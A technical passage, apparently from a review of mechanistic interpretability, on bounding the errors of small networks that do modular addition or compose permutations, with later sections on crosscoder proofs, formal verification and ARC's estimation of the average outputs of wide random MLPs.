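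This bound is looser than necessary, because the same neurons produce both logits. The difference between two cosine waves of the same frequency is another cosine wave, and its amplitude is 2|sin(kd/2)| for answers that are d apart. This amplitude should replace 2 as the multiplier for each frequency's bound. For the answer that is off by 19, the possible error drops to 1.8, safely below the margin. The same calculation rules out every other wrong answer, as long as a = b.

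The bound doesn't guarantee a correct answer for other pairs. When a − b = 4, the factors |cos(k(a−b)/2)| are 0.83, 0.77, 0.24 and 0.03 for frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and they shrink both the margins and the errors. An answer that is off by 20 is fairly close to the right answer on the circle at the first three frequencies. It is almost opposite at frequency 22, but the neurons at that frequency now contribute almost nothing. The margin is 0.46, which is smaller than the possible error of 0.51.

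So even with equal weights and everything else left out, the bounds do not guarantee that the network adds correctly. Yet the network gets all 3,481 sums right, and this example would pass easily with true errors less than a tenth as large as the bounds.

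## What the bound leaves out, and the step to whole-network guarantees

The integration bound covers only the main frequency of each neuron and only the absolute-value half of ReLU. The omitted parts are small, but they visibly change the network's logits.

### A mismatch in the logits

If the integral explained everything, the pizza formula would fit the logits best. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas and found the opposite for the full logits:

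| R² of the fit | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full logits | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Contribution of the absolute-value half | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The absolute-value half does what the integral predicts. Something in the linear half, x/2, must therefore remove most of the dependence on a − b. It cannot be the main wave, whose integral comes entirely from the absolute-value half. (An appendix of the preprint prints the integrals of the two halves the wrong way round.)

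### The secondary frequency

The explanation is in the few percent of each neuron's input that the main wave does not account for. The second-largest wave almost always has twice the main frequency. For example, neurons with main frequency 12 have a secondary frequency of 24. Neurons with main frequency 22 have a secondary frequency of 15, which is equivalent to 44 because the two add up to 59 and so give the same cosines at whole numbers.

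The phase of the secondary wave is about 2φ + π. Adding π reverses the sign of a cosine, so the input weights are approximately

inᵢ(a) ≈ rᵢ [cos(ka + φᵢ) − β cos(2ka + 2φᵢ)]

where β is the size of the secondary wave relative to the main one. After attention has averaged a and b, the secondary part becomes −β cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b) + 2φᵢ). The linear half passes on half of this, and the output weights multiply it by cos(kc + 2φᵢ). Both waves now complete two cycles per turn, so their product does not cancel, and the integral over φ is

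−(π/2) · β · cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

The main wave therefore contributes only through the absolute-value half of ReLU, while the secondary wave, taken by itself, contributes only through the linear half.

This helps most where the pizza signal nearly vanishes. When a − b = 4, the pizza factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| at frequency 22 is 0.027, which is why the bound failed to rule out a wrong answer for such pairs. For the same pairs, −cos(k(a−b)) is 0.999, so the secondary wave contributes at almost full strength. If β is 1/6, the main wave contributes at most 0.018 and the secondary wave 0.26.

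A Fourier expansion shows why the result looks like the clock. The pizza factor is roughly 0.64 + 0.42 cos(k(a−b)), plus smaller terms. Multiplying by ⅔ gives 0.42 + 0.28 cos(k(a−b)). The secondary wave subtracts 1.57β cos(k(a−b)), so a β of 0.18 would cancel the cos(k(a−b)) term and leave nearly the same signal for every pair (a, b).

A β of 1/6 in every neuron would reproduce both R² values for the full logits. It would take up less than 3% of the variance in a neuron's input, which is compatible with the 96% or more that the main wave explains in most neurons. This simple model is not complete, however, since it predicts a clock R² of 0.78 for the absolute-value half, not 0.85. The table shows the multiplier of cos(k(a+b−c)) when ReLU acts on both waves together:

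| Pizza factor | Main wave only | Both waves, β = 1/6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.027 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The secondary wave weakens the strongest signals and strengthens the weakest. Yip and colleagues describe it as helping throughout, because of a slip in a double-angle formula. With D for the coefficient of cos(k(a−b)), which is negative, the correct step is

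D cos(k(a−b)) = 2D cos²(k(a−b)/2) − D

The squared term is never positive. The preprint has 2D² in place of 2D and concludes that the term is never negative. The network gains from −D, but when a and b are close together on the circle, it loses part of that gain or more than it gained.

The same effect is visible directly in the weights. The 59 × 59 table that describes the linear half consists mainly of waves of the form cos(kc − 2ka). Adding the columns for a and b gives

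cos(kc − 2ka) + cos(kc − 2kb) = 2 cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

Since the coefficients are negative, the linear half lowers the scores of the answers 2a and 2b, which are 21 and 1 for 40 + 30. He et al. found that an idealised network with squared inputs and every frequency gives false peaks at these two answers, each half as high as the peak at the right one. The secondary wave counteracts the corresponding weakness in the ReLU network.

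The pattern also appears in the other training runs. About 84% of neurons have a secondary frequency of twice the main one. Among these neurons, the phase rule holds with an R² above 0.9 in most frequency groups. Yip and colleagues found no such general rule for the third- and fourth-largest waves.

### Swapping the activation function

Yip and colleagues say that the network would still work with the absolute-value half alone. He and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their modulo-23 networks. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions, without any retraining:

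| Function at test time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU | 100% |
| Absolute value | 100% |
| x² | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3%. He and colleagues conclude that the network depends on the function's even part, which stays the same when x changes sign. For ReLU, this part is |x|/2.

The success of the absolute value is good evidence for this. The failure of x is much weaker evidence. A network without a nonlinear step could not solve the task anyway, so the failure does not show that the linear half is useless alongside the absolute value. He et al. argue that the linear half cancels when the phases in a group are balanced, but their argument covers only neurons with a single frequency, not those with a secondary wave.

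### Are the clock and the pizza different algorithms?

A network with fixed attention, the supposed pizza type, has logits that look like the clock's because of the secondary wave. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found the reverse in networks with ordinary attention. They downloaded one that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and examined the inputs to ReLU for one group of neurons. The points for all pairs (a, b) filled a disc, as in a pizza network, whereas a clock would place them on a circle, at the angle k(a+b). Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

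Their explanation is based on the input phases. Suppose each neuron receives one cosine wave in a and one in b. If the two waves have equal phases, everything the group receives depends only on cos ka + cos kb and sin ka + sin kb, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the group's input depends on four coordinates and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the clock's circle.

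Across hundreds of networks with either kind of attention, neurons were usually most active when a and b were equal or close, as equal phases would imply. The torus appeared in networks that received the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise in practice.

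The two types are clearly more alike than Zhong and colleagues suggested, but the geometry before ReLU does not determine the form of the logits. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, a secondary wave that accounted for a few percent of the variance was enough to make the clock formula fit better than the pizza formula. Two networks with nearly identical discs could therefore have logits that depend on a − b to different degrees.

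In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for what the networks have in common at a more abstract level. Their template is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

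A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. Instead, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Different frequencies give different sets, and the right answer is the number these sets share. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with p, and they measured logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs.

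This description deliberately leaves the implementation open, and McCracken and colleagues accept that the underlying circuits may differ. Numerical integration is one way for a layer to implement it. But the description could not replace the integral in a proof, because an error bound depends on how the neurons' contributions add up.

### What Yip and colleagues left unfinished

A bound on the logits themselves would have to cover every term. The main wave's contribution through the linear half is not exactly zero, because the neurons are irregularly spaced. The layer's biases and the side path around the MLP also contribute. Yip and colleagues have not yet derived such a bound, but they propose to write each trained matrix as an idealised matrix plus noise, expand the formula for the logits and bound the noise terms one by one.

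The secondary wave shows why this step could be difficult. The absolute values |x + ε| and |x| differ by at most |ε|. If a proof used this inequality to treat a secondary wave with β = 1/6 as noise, it would have to allow an error of up to 2π/6, or about 1.05, compared with an average signal of 0.85. That error alone would make the bound vacuous, so the idealised network would need to include the secondary wave.

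Yip and colleagues also want a description of the whole network that a program can check in linear time. They expect it to list the frequencies, each group's neurons in order, and each neuron's width and phase. It would also specify how the embedding, attention and output matrices place the circles in the network's 128-dimensional space.

Their last concern is that the analysis took extensive mathematical exploration by hand, and they say the approach needs automated tools to be of any practical use. One idea is to approximate each layer by the first few terms of its Fourier expansion and combine these approximations into formulas for the neurons of interest. They think this might work best for networks that process signals or solve differential equations, where Fourier methods are already common.

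### Accuracy guarantees for permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy guarantees for networks with a ReLU layer in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Jason Gross co-wrote both papers. The networks have one hidden layer and no attention, and their task is to combine two permutations of five objects. The 120 possible permutations form the group S₅, so there are 14,400 input pairs.

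Their program works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network from the trained weights and the proposed explanation.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin between right and wrong answers.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can reduce that margin.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

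The second step takes little compute for the idealised network. In a typical case, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and permuting the objects permutes the vectors. One group of neurons has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Changing the input permutations only changes which neuron does which part of the computation, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 input pairs, and a single run is enough to find it.

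Wu and colleagues replace the trained network with a complete finite sum rather than an integral, so they have no integration error to bound. The same argument would work for modular addition only if the neurons' phases were evenly spaced in a suitable way.

They trained 100 networks and obtained these results:

| | Brute force | New explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 2.20 s | 0.75 s |
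| Average accuracy guaranteed | 100% | 50.4% |
| Networks with a guarantee of at least 95% | 100 | 45 |

The guarantee is close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Among the 55 networks in which Wu and colleagues found no departure from their explanation, the guarantee averages 91.7%.

For m neurons and a group of size G, the proof takes time proportional to mG², compared with mG³ for brute force. The network has on the order of mG weights, so the proof takes roughly G times as many steps as one that is linear in the number of weights, and G is 120 here. Yip and colleagues bounded only part of a layer's error, under a stricter limit on computation than Wu and colleagues, who got guarantees about whole networks.

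In some of the failures, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group varied. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In other failures, some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the sum by numerical integration, as in modular addition, but they did not test this.

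They also turned an earlier explanation of the same task into a proof, which guaranteed 0% for every network. Experiments that intervene on a network's internal values had not exposed this weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not describe, the results were qualitatively similar. A tight bound therefore supports an explanation more strongly than such experiments do, but a vacuous bound is weaker evidence against one, because the proof may use needlessly pessimistic estimates.

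### Larger networks

Wu and colleagues still had to work out their proof by hand for one kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) names this as the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks, and proposes a recipe that turns any crosscoder into a proof without a new argument for each task. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a list of features and uses a few of them at a time to reconstruct the activity in many layers of the original network.

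The proof follows the reconstruction error through the layers. If the error after one layer is at most ε, the error after the next is at most

K · ε + (new error in that layer)

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. In an MLP, the proof assigns each neuron to the single feature that affects it most and counts the influence of all other features as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total influence on a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised its share to 80%, while the reconstruction error grew by 20%.

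The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the full model. The paper therefore automates writing the proof, but not finding an explanation good enough to make the proof useful.

Formal verification, which uses general-purpose software to prove properties of a network, has a similar limit. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify how far sparse, more readable stand-ins can deviate from the layers of language models. Their guarantees hold for a region around one sentence, built from synonyms of its words. For one layer of GPT-2, training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the certified error by about 90%. The verifiers do not yet scale to a full model, so Ladner and Althoff construct the region separately at each layer instead of tracing it through the network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz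 and Bassan (2026) automate more of the search, with algorithms that find the parts of vision models responsible for a behaviour and prove that the result holds over continuous ranges of inputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up worst-case certainty. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes how to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers. It starts from the bell curves that neuron inputs follow in very wide random networks and tracks the most important deviations from them.

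For a network with n neurons per layer, averaging over sampled inputs takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε², for a fixed depth and small enough ε. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It can also estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a sample that takes a similar amount of computation. The proofs are in the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

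These proofs concern the average error over randomly chosen weights, so they do not guarantee the estimate for any particular network. They also apply only before training. Training can make complicated deviations from the bell curve important, and the method would need information about which of them to track. ARC plans to supply this information as "advice" and update it with every training step, but expects this to be much harder than the random case.
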